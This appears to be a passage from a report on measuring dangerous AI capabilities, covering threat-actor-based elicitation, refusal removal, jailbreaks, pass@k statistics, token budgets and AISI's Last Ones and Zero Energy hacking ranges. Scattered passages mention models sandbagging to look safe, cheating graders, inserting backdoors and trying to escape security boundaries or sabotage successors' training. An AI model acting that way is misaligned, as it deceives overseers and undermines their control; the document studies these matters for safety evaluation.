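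A company might need to report both the model's score and the deployed system's score. Suppose the invented company's model, with refusals removed, still solves 44 of its 200 tasks, and a filter blocks the output in 42 of those. The model scores 22% and the deployed system scores 1%. The system's score helps in judging what customers could do, but the model's score matters more if thieves might copy the weights, since they wouldn't have to run the filter.

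Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the packed glass is still disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. On their view, we should say that the filtered model can produce harmful text with the filter off, not simply that it can produce harmful text. This has the advantage of making people state the conditions. But Lewis assumes that two things with exactly the same internal properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. An exact duplicate of a glass exists only in a thought experiment, but anyone who copies a model's weights makes an exact duplicate of the model. It would be strange to say that a stolen copy can do something the original can't when both consist of the same numbers.

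Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, propose a way to tell which system has a disposition. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but no two of them can, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole system. Barack and Jaegle also argue that nothing can be its own fink. If part of a system always prevents a result, then either the system lacks the disposition to produce it, or we have drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place. For a perfect filter, this test leads to the same conclusion as Harding and Sharadin's, that the combined system lacks the ability and the model without the filter has it.

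Barack and Jaegle also argue that an ability to do tasks always belongs to an agent together with its context, because performance usually drops when the context changes. The large effect of Project Naptime's scaffold on GPT-4 Turbo partly supports this. But two models can perform very differently in the same scaffold, and that difference must come from the models. It therefore still makes sense to talk about a model's capability if we specify the scaffold.

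Refusal training is harder to classify than a filter because its effects are in the weights along with the model's skills. Choi imagines a glass whose internal structure would remove its fragility the moment someone struck it, and he says the glass isn't fragile. Several philosophers, including Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara, disagree. If Choi is right, a model that could never be made to attempt an attack lacks the ability to carry one out, as it does under Harding and Sharadin's revised definition. If his critics are right, the model may have an ability that its training always blocks. The dispute matters only when no prompt gets past the refusals.

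### Success in enough situations

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, propose that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations in which someone strikes it. This replaces the search for a single "if" statement that captures the disposition. A fragile glass qualifies because it would break in enough of these situations, even though it would survive in packing or under a sorcerer's protection. A steel bar would not break in enough of them to qualify, even if it would break in a few odd ones. The account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a plain yes-or-no condition can't explain.

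Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, uses the same idea to replace both the "would if they tried" theories of ability and the view that success only has to be possible. The sufficient proportion and the situations that matter both vary with context. For example, some people can do a handstand, but very few can do one while drunk.

A proportion of situations is hard to define. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that each situation has to be maximally specific. If a situation left open whether a glass was wrapped in packing material, for instance, there would be no fact about whether the glass would break. But there seem to be infinitely many maximally specific situations, and it isn't clear what it means for a glass to break in 60% of them.

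Part of this problem goes away for language models, because a model with a limit on input length has a finite number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. But nearly all of them are gibberish, so a model that succeeded with every sensible prompt would still have a success rate close to zero across all prompts. Someone has to decide which prompts to count and how much weight to give each, which is much the same as choosing the conditions.

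Averaging over prompts can also hide how well the best prompt works, and an attacker would reuse that prompt. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on each of 100 practice networks. The first prompt gets the model into 80 networks, the second into 30 and the other eight into none. That makes 110 successes in 1,000 runs, or 11%. But an attacker who used only the first prompt would get into 80% of the networks.

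Suppose also that the second prompt works on 15 of the 20 networks where the first one fails. Then at least one prompt works on 95 of the 100 networks, and a tester could report 95%. But an attacker would reach 95% only if they knew in advance which prompt works on which network, or had time to try both.

One way to deal with this (the proposal is the author's own) is to take the best case over what the attacker controls and the average over what the attacker doesn't control:

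score = max over c in C of [average over e in E of s(c, e)].

Here C is the set of set-ups the attacker could choose, E is the set of targets and other circumstances the attacker cannot choose, and s(c, e) is the model's chance of success with set-up c in circumstance e. The score in the example is 80%. This method keeps what is useful in the proportion accounts, but nine worse prompts don't lower the score when there is a good one. The tester still has to choose C and E, and the score could change a lot with a different set of networks.

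### Comparing five limits

The discussion so far suggests five ways to limit the ideal conditions. A tester could require:

- that the model's output is directed at the task, as in Harding and Sharadin's definition
- that the model's weights stay the same
- that nobody supplies the answer, or the step that makes the task hard
- that the model succeeds under many different conditions
- that the cost of finding and using the conditions stays within a budget

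The table compares the limits on six cases. Each limit's column adds only that limit to the bare rule that a model has a capability if it succeeds under some conditions. "Right" means that the resulting rule gives the verdict in the second column. The comparison and verdicts are the author's own.

| Case | Correct verdict | Directed at the task | Same weights | Answer not supplied | Many conditions | Within a budget |
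|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses, except under one cheap jailbreak | Capable | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The prompt contains the answer | Not shown to be capable | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A random generator has unlimited tries | Not capable | Right | Wrong | Depends | Depends | Right |
| The tester retrains the model on the answers | Original not shown to be capable | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
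| An expert does the hard step | Model not shown to be capable | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Depends |
| A perfect filter blocks the output | Model capable, deployed system not | Right | Right | Right | Depends | Depends |

With no limit, the bare rule would give the right answer for the refusal and the filter but the wrong answer for the other four cases. Requiring normal conditions would reverse all six results, which is the same dilemma as before.

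Requiring the output to be directed at the task works well, but not when an expert helps. The model may make a real attempt at its part of a break-in while the expert does the part it couldn't do. This requirement excludes a retrained model that only recites answers, because reciting isn't an attempt at the task. But if the retraining taught the model a real skill, its attempts would be real too, and the requirement would wrongly count them as evidence of what the original model can do.

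Requiring the weights to stay the same rules out false successes that come from retraining, but not the others on the list. It can also hide real capabilities. If fine-tuning were the only way to get past a model's refusals, a tester who wasn't allowed to fine-tune would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

The ban on supplying the answer gives an unclear result for the random generator (Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM). Picking out one sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 156 bits, as much as it takes to write the sequence down. So a tester who searches the generator's output for an answer they already know has, in effect, supplied it. But if the sequence is a password, the tester can try each output on the lock without knowing the answer beforehand. The ban is also unclear about hints. Telling a model to look closely at the login page doesn't give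 it the attack, but on some tasks, working out where to look might be most of the difficulty.

If we required success under many conditions, we would wrongly conclude that the model in the refusal example lacks the capability, because it fails under every prompt except one. The random generator would fail in nearly all situations if each try counted as a separate situation, but succeed in nearly all of them if every situation included unlimited tries. The result for the filter example would similarly depend on how many of the situations include a filter.

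A budget excludes the random generator but few of the cheap tricks. Pasting an answer into a prompt is free, and retraining a model on 200 answers may not cost much. A budget excludes the expert only if the expert's fee exceeds it. In the filter case, the result can depend on whose budget it is, because the developer can switch the filter off for free, while an outsider might have to steal the weights.

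If a tester combines several limits, a success counts only if it passes all of them. One limit can therefore make up for another that is too loose, but adding limits can't bring back successes that an overly strict one wrongly excludes. That is a reason to apply the "many conditions" limit only to circumstances the attacker can't choose, instead of using it in its simple form.

Requiring directed output and banning supplied answers would together give the correct verdict in all six cases, but these limits don't restrict how much effort a tester can put in. A tester could spend months teaching a weak model to hack, using lessons that contained none of the test's answers, and the model's successes would satisfy both. Banning changes to the weights would rule this out, but it would also rule out a short round of training that only removed refusals. A budget could allow the short training and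 exclude the long one. The same model might then have a capability on a budget of $5 million and lack it on a budget of $500, and none of these theories of ability gives a reason to prefer either figure.

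## Setting the conditions by who would use the model

The main practical way to limit the ideal conditions is to name a threat actor and count as the best case whatever that actor could get out of the model. The choice between a budget of $500 and one of $5 million is then less arbitrary, because it depends on what the actor could spend. Depending on whom it is worried about, a company should find out what a teenager could do with a chat account or what thieves could do with a copy of the weights.

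In the scoring formula given earlier, C was the set of set-ups an attacker could choose. Naming an actor, a, replaces it with C_a, which contains only the set-ups this actor could find and afford:

score for actor a = max over c in C_a of [average over e in E of s(c, e)].

A free set-up is still out of reach for someone who would never think of it, much as the winning button was for Lizzie. But a novice can use a jailbreak that somebody else has posted online, so C_a also depends on what other people publish.

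### Describing an actor

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes malicious users as differing in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and their computing resources. For example, a virologist who can't program and a programmer who knows no virology would get different results from the same model.

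A tester who wants to turn an actor into test conditions has to settle six things (the list is the author's own):

- **Access:** a chat window, a programming interface through which the actor's own software can send prompts, or the weights themselves
- **Skill:** both in elicitation and in the subject of the attack
- **Money:** for computation, equipment and wages
- **Time:** for preparing the model and for the attack
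- **Tools:** the software and equipment that the actor already has or could get
- **Human help:** whom the actor can consult or hire, and which parts of the task those people may do

Published descriptions usually specify only some of these. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how far a model would help with misuse, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field. This person can hold long conversations with the model through a commercial API but has no laboratory. Anthropic, in a footnote to its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. Neither description includes a time limit.

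The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a fuller description of attackers. Its glossary describes a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target. However, this description is meant to help companies protect themselves against intruders, and the Code doesn't give testers a similar one for eliciting a model's capabilities.

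### One capability, three actors

The invented company wants to know whether its model can break into networks. The table describes three actors it might worry about.

| | Lone novice | Funded group | The model acting by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Chat window, with refusals and filters | The weights | Whatever its deployment allows |
| Skill | Basic computing | Professional hackers and engineers | Its own |
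| Money | $200 | €1 million | The computation it can use |
| Time | One month | Six months | As long as it is running |
| Tools | Free hacking software | Its own scaffold and attack tools | Those in its deployment |
| Human help | Online forums | Experts who can do the hard steps | None |

The 4% run is too strict for the novice, who can copy a jailbreak from a forum. The 22% run doesn't fit either, because it had no refusals, and a jailbreak may not remove them all. It also left out the novice, who has to run the commands, understand the error messages and notice when the model is wrong. A better test would give people like the novice the release version, some published jailbreaks and a month to work.

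The funded group can train away the model's refusals and run it without the company's filters. The 47% run is a reasonable starting point for this actor, but probably a low one, because the group might build better tools and its hackers can take over when the model gets stuck. Even the 93% run may be relevant, because if the target uses common commercial software, the group could build near-copies of its network and train the model on them.

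When the model acts by itself, nobody chooses a prompt to help it attack, trains it further, or does a hard step for it. Refusals don't count here, because they reflect the model's propensity to attempt an attack, not its capability. The tester should provide the same tools as the deployment and allow ten attempts only if nine failures wouldn't set off an alarm.

These conditions can't simply be ranked from strict to generous, because a model acting by itself has no experts to call on but may already be inside a network that the funded group would spend months trying to enter. Anthropic expects the near-term possibility of sabotage by AI systems to apply mostly to systems used extensively inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors and with evidence about their safety.

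### Finding someone to stand in for the attacker

A company can't invite a criminal group to take part in its tests, so it has to use a substitute. Joshua Clymer (2025), in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, explains what the substitute has to achieve. He treats a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper bound, a number that some measure of harm will not exceed in a particular deployment, such as how many backdoors (hidden ways in) a model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer builds a safer task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the best performance it can on that task, and uses the result to estimate the bound.

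Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on the dangerous behaviour that something the model encounters in deployment might "unlock", even if nobody asked for it. The two kinds can involve the same techniques, and a thorough evaluation often needs both.

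For the first kind, the developer uses a red team, people who attack a system to test it. Clymer's test is whether the red team is more capable than the people it stands in for. He imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors and compares it with all the terrorists likely to be working alone. The team is probably larger, and its members are probably more skilled. If so, the terrorists probably can't do what the team fails to do.

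This comparison is easier to make than a list of everything an attacker might try. It still requires some judgement, since a hundred contractors who all think alike could miss a trick that one stubborn amateur finds. Anthropic has set itself a goal that would test part of the comparison directly. It wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. (A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report flaws.)

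When the model would act by itself, the substitute is another version of the model, or the same model with different instructions. In one study that Clymer describes, a red team prompted models to insert backdoors while solving programming problems, and the researchers used the results to estimate how many backdoors such models might insert in real use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

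It is harder to tell whether this kind of substitute is strong enough, because counting people and comparing their skills doesn't help. A model might do worse in the test than in deployment because it underperforms on purpose to look safe, or because it retains some aversion to harmful tasks even after training meant to remove its refusals. Clymer also suggests that it might imitate how a human would do the task when it has a better method. The developer has to show that each of these problems is unlikely, or that training has removed it.

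### What a person can do with the model

Harding and Sharadin's definition covers whether a model can break into a network, but not whether a user can break in with the model. The two can differ, because a model that could carry out a whole attack might be of little use to someone who can't follow its instructions.

Researchers test the second claim by measuring uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary resources such as search engines, the model by itself, and people with the model. From these they calculate two ratios:

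uplift ratio = people with the model ÷ people without it

synergy ratio = people with the model ÷ the better of people alone and the model alone

Suppose the invented company runs this study with novices and experts, and gets the following success rates.

| Participants (invented example) | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
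| Novices | 3% | 12% | 22% | 4 | 0.55 |
| Experts | 40% | 60% | 22% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The novices do better with the model than without it, but the model does better still on its own. The experts do better with the model than either they or the model do alone. The model adds only 9 percentage points to the novices' success rate, compared with 20 to the experts', but the novices have the higher uplift ratio. Which result is more worrying depends partly on how many novices and experts might want to attack.

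The uplift ratio can mislead when people's success rate without the model is high or near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a study might be designed to detect. But nobody who already succeeds more than 20% of the time can improve fivefold, so the experts could never meet that standard. If nobody succeeds without the model and some people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. In a small study this could easily be a false alarm, because even if 20 unaided people all fail, their true success rate could be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

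Studies also report uplift in different ways. In the virus-protocol study, people with a model had 4.7 times the odds of success, which differs from an uplift ratio because that compares success rates. If 20% of the unaided people had succeeded, the success rate with the model would be about 54%, an uplift ratio of 2.7.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also warn against treating a statistically insignificant result as evidence of safety, unless a further test shows that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. By this standard, the lack of a significant effect in the laboratory trial with 153 participants doesn't show that models give no help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies,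 including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffered from missing control conditions, samples that were too small and methods too inconsistent to compare.

The answer also depends on which tools the comparison group has. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the website AI Lab Watch, quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. A company that used today's tools instead, including its competitors' chatbots, would probably measure less uplift from the same model. That might be a fair estimate of what its own release adds, but it could hide a growing danger from AI as a whole.

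### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice bases its standard for elicitation partly on who might misuse the model. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the scaffolds and tools they expect in ordinary use, including those in planned products.

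The Code leaves it to each company to identify the relevant actors in its own risk scenarios. It also asks companies to give testers enough computation, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that might lower the scores. For most risks, it considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for testing, while the attackers in its glossary have several months. More people or better access could make up for the shorter time, but a company that relied on four weeks would need to explain why they were enough.

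The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the testing of eight developers' models with Appendix 3.2. It records practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests and scoring that allows five attempts at a task.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company still applied it to Astra in September 2026, during the rewrite that Constantin reported. Its threshold for known biological and chemical threats covers help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The hacking threshold that OpenAI judged Astra to have met covers a model that works without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, a one-time test gives only a lower bound on capability. That is a sensible warning, but Clymer's method needs an upper bound, so a developer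 would have to add a safety margin or show that its red team was stronger than the attackers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, names an actor in most of its thresholds, but its main sections have no general rule on elicitation like the European one. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises to publish regular risk reports that describe the threats, the evidence about each model's capabilities and the reasoning behind its conclusions. This makes it easier to change the tests as models improve, but harder for outsiders to know beforehand how hard the testers will try.

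*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company had justified the claim that its elicitation was thorough enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors. To score highly, a company had to explain why its methods would give an upper bound on what those actors could elicit, with details such as how much computation it would use for fine-tuning.

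| Company | Score for matching elicitation to threat actors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% |

Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI with expertly describing several elicitation strategies. Anthropic and Microsoft recognised that they needed to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no figures. Anthropic's score is for an earlier version of its policy. Google DeepMind's framework, which sets "Critical Capability Levels" for its models, received half marks. The scores measure what companies promised in public, so a company with a score of zero might still test its models thoroughly.

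### Objections to choosing an actor

Any description of an attacker is partly a guess, because nobody knows exactly who will misuse a model. But a company that names no actor still has to decide how hard its testers should try. In practice, it defaults to what its own evaluation team can do in the time left before the release. A written description at least lets other people object, for example by arguing that attackers might have more money. The company can also test for several actors, or choose a red team that is clearly stronger than any of them, so that small errors in the description don't matter. But with a very strong red team, the company may restrict a model that no realistic attacker could use for harm.

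A description of who would use the model can also go out of date, so a test that matches those users well may match them poorly a year later. Attackers can use better scaffolds as soon as someone publishes them, and a novice might ask another AI model to build one. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside their models, such as the falling cost of elicitation. OpenAI scored 90% for matching threat actors but 0% for committing to repeat its evaluations at regular intervals.

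The problem is worse when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then get them. Clymer doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. A red team can keep up with a lone terrorist by reading the same published research, but it can't do in advance the work that thousands of researchers will do over years.

Clymer suggests that developers forecast improvements and monitor them, repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Monitoring works well while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can still discover that the model has become more dangerous, but it can't take back the copies, so it has to rely on a forecast and on a worst-case test before release, like the one OpenAI ran on its gpt-oss models. The AI Security Institute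 cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computation would have. A forecast that assumed no further gains of this kind could be badly wrong.

There is also a philosophical objection. If a model can break into networks for a funded group but not for a novice, its capability seems to depend on the user rather than being a property of the model. Jin and colleagues accept something like this when they define a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an attacker along the path from access to harm. They measure what the model knows about dangerous subjects, how well it resists repeated attempts to get past its safeguards, and how useful its harmful answers are. Because these measurements include resistance, they suit an attacker who can only use the commercial service, but not one who has stolen the weights.

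A property can depend on other things and still belong to the object. A lock may resist a teenager with a hairpin but not a locksmith, and this is a fact about the lock. Similarly, we can specify the actor and still be describing the model's capability, just as we can when we specify the scaffold.

This reply works only if the description of the actor includes a date. Suppose a novice with $200 gets into 12% of networks this year. Next year, the same novice with the same budget and the same model weights gets into 30%, because someone has published a better scaffold. The company should therefore claim that its model gives a novice a 12% success rate with the methods available this year, and should expect that figure to go out of date.

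## Deciding how many attempts and how much computation to allow

An attacker can spend money and time to get more work from the model, so a tester has to decide how many times the model may try a task and how much computation it may use on each try. The invented company's rise from 22% to 47% came partly from allowing ten attempts.

### What repeated attempts do to a score

Researchers use the name pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

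pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 0.2% of the time looks almost useless. Over 500 attempts, however, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63,

or about 63%. After 1,500 attempts it is about 95%. The model and the prompt are the same in each case.

The formula gives the wrong result if a tester puts in a success rate averaged over tasks. The invented model solved 22% of its tasks in one attempt, so the formula gives about 92% for ten attempts (1 − 0.78¹⁰), but the model reached only 47%, even with tools. The 22% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving one task and no chance of solving another. Its average is 20%, so the formula gives 89% for ten attempts. But the model will almost certainly solve the first task and never solve the second, so its score will be about 50%. A tester should therefore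 work out pass@k for each task and then take the average.

If a tester has run n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Published results often mix the two kinds of score. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on the CyScenarioBench benchmark. It also reports that the model solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges in a separate set "at least once". The second result is a pass@k score, so readers need to know k before they can compare it with other scores.

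### Recognising the right answer

A 63% chance that at least one of 500 answers is right helps only someone who can identify a right one. Someone who picks an answer at random still has a 0.2% chance of being right. So pass@k measures what the model can do together with a way to check its answers, such as a program, a human reviewer or a trial of each answer.

Attempts at some tasks are easy to check. An attacker who tries a password, for example, finds out at once whether it opens the account. But a novice given 500 versions of a protocol for growing a virus may find them all equally convincing, and trying just one could take weeks in a laboratory. An expert could discard most of the bad versions, but the model would then get credit for some of the expert's work.

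An imperfect checker can still be useful if the answers it accepts are easy to test. For example, if a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones, then from 500 attempts at the 0.2% task it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones on average. Trying all eleven is easy if they are passwords, but it might take a year if they are laboratory protocols.

The tester's own grading program can also be wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Extra attempts give a model more chances to find a flaw in the grading program, so testers need to look at how the model succeeded, especially when it did so only once in hundreds of attempts.

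Even with a perfect checker, failures may have a cost. Suppose that a defender notices each failed attempt with probability q, and that the attack is over once this happens. For the attack to continue after an attempt, the attempt must fail and go unnoticed, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

chance of success within k attempts = p × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r).

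The table uses this formula for the model with a 0.2% chance per attempt.

| Attempts allowed | No failures noticed | 1% of failures noticed | 5% of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 18% | 12% | 3.8% |
| 500 | 63% | 17% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 17% | 3.9% |

Going from 500 attempts to 1,500 gains an attacker almost nothing if the defender notices even one failure in a hundred. But detection limits only the attempts on the real network. An attacker who can build a copy can fail on it as often as they like, then use the methods that worked against the real network. A test that represents such an attacker could allow many attempts on the copy and very few on the real network.

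### One long attempt or many short ones

AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways to use more compute on a model. Parallel compute is split across several shorter attempts, any of which might succeed, while serial compute goes to one long attempt, in which the model can explore and correct its mistakes.

The number of attempts and the computation allowed per attempt are not interchangeable. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a 2026 conference paper, found that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies relatively little between successful runs. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, twenty runs of 1 million tokens will probably all fail, while a single run of 20 million has a reasonable chance, even though both use the same total. In the formula, p is close to zero for every short run, so raising k hardly helps.

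When AISI raised its token limit, its estimates of both models' hacking ability and their rate of progress rose substantially. AISI measures a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, which is how long a skilled person would take to complete tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. When it compared that limit with one of 50 million, the leading models' estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper.

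A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software engineering. Still, this relationship explains why about 8% of the tasks in AISI's hacking suite remained unsolved until the limit reached 10 million tokens or more.

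More computation doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. The checker problem therefore also arises within a single long attempt, because a model that can't detect an error has no basis for correcting it.

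AISI and Irregular reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. Yet many evaluations still use a single restrictive budget, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, in which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. A low score from such an evaluation may reflect the budget more than the model's capabilities.

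### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the takeover until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, twelve times the limit it used for its earlier time-horizon estimates.

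In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. There were no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Of the 120 possible groups of three attempts, 35 contain no success, so the estimated pass@3 is 71%.

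OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's 32-step hacking task. gentic.news reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a report on later AISI results, gave 3 of 10. The difference hardly matters, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most twice in ten attempts about 38% of the time. The later report also covers a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

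AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had taken control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. (Earlier sections call GPT-6 Astra "Astra", and GPT-6.2 Astra is its successor.) Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by an unrelated technical problem.

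The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

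If AISI counts tokens in the same way in both studies, a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped the median run after about 3% of its work. Even the 50-million limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes into failures. At the median run's cost of about $2.30 per million tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost less than $6, and few attackers would give up after spending that little.

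### Which conditions belong to a best case

The Zero Energy result depends on several conditions, and the earlier distinction between what an attacker can and can't choose helps sort them.

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. This is appropriate for measuring best-case capability, but not for estimating what ordinary customers can do with the safeguards on. Many more people may soon have similarly capable models without safeguards, though. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, to reach similar hacking ability during 2027.

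The network had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to an attack. An attacker can't choose whether a network has such defenders, so their absence belongs in a best case only if the claim is about networks without a security team. Such networks exist, and Haigh thinks the newest models could perhaps compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. But the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, as he also said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A 15-hour run would give that team a long time to notice the attack.

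Because of a setup error, both models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". It goes beyond the best case for an outsider who still has to get in. It may be about right for an attacker who is already inside, or for a model that a company has deployed on its own network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

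Other conditions made the test stricter than a best case. Nobody helped the models, and AISI acknowledges that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. That is one reason AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. They are a lower bound on what the models can do from the same starting position in a similar undefended network. Less initial access or the presence of defenders could lower the success rate.

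### Where to set the limit

The most direct limit is the attacker's budget. The lone novice in the previous section had $200, which would pay for one median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra but less than half of one by GPT-6 Astra. A single model update therefore brought the attack within the novice's budget, though the novice would still have to get past the safeguards. As prices fall, the same number of dollars will buy more tokens. The tester should state the budget in both dollars and tokens, and allow for computation getting cheaper.

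This limit is also hard to apply to rich attackers, who can spend everything on one target while a tester has to cover many tasks. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* called for five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The total could reach almost 27 billion tokens, or about $61,000 at the Zero Energy price. A group with €1 million could spend far more than that on a single network. The paper found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, but that it is hard to predict which new tasks each generation will be able to complete.

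Evaluators could also let the model spend as much as a human expert would charge for the same work. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work for The Last Ones would cost $2,000, which would buy about 870 million tokens at the Zero Energy price. This limit grows with the length of the task, so it doesn't cut off long tasks as a flat limit does. METR (2026) also argues that comparisons with people help us generalise to entirely new tasks.

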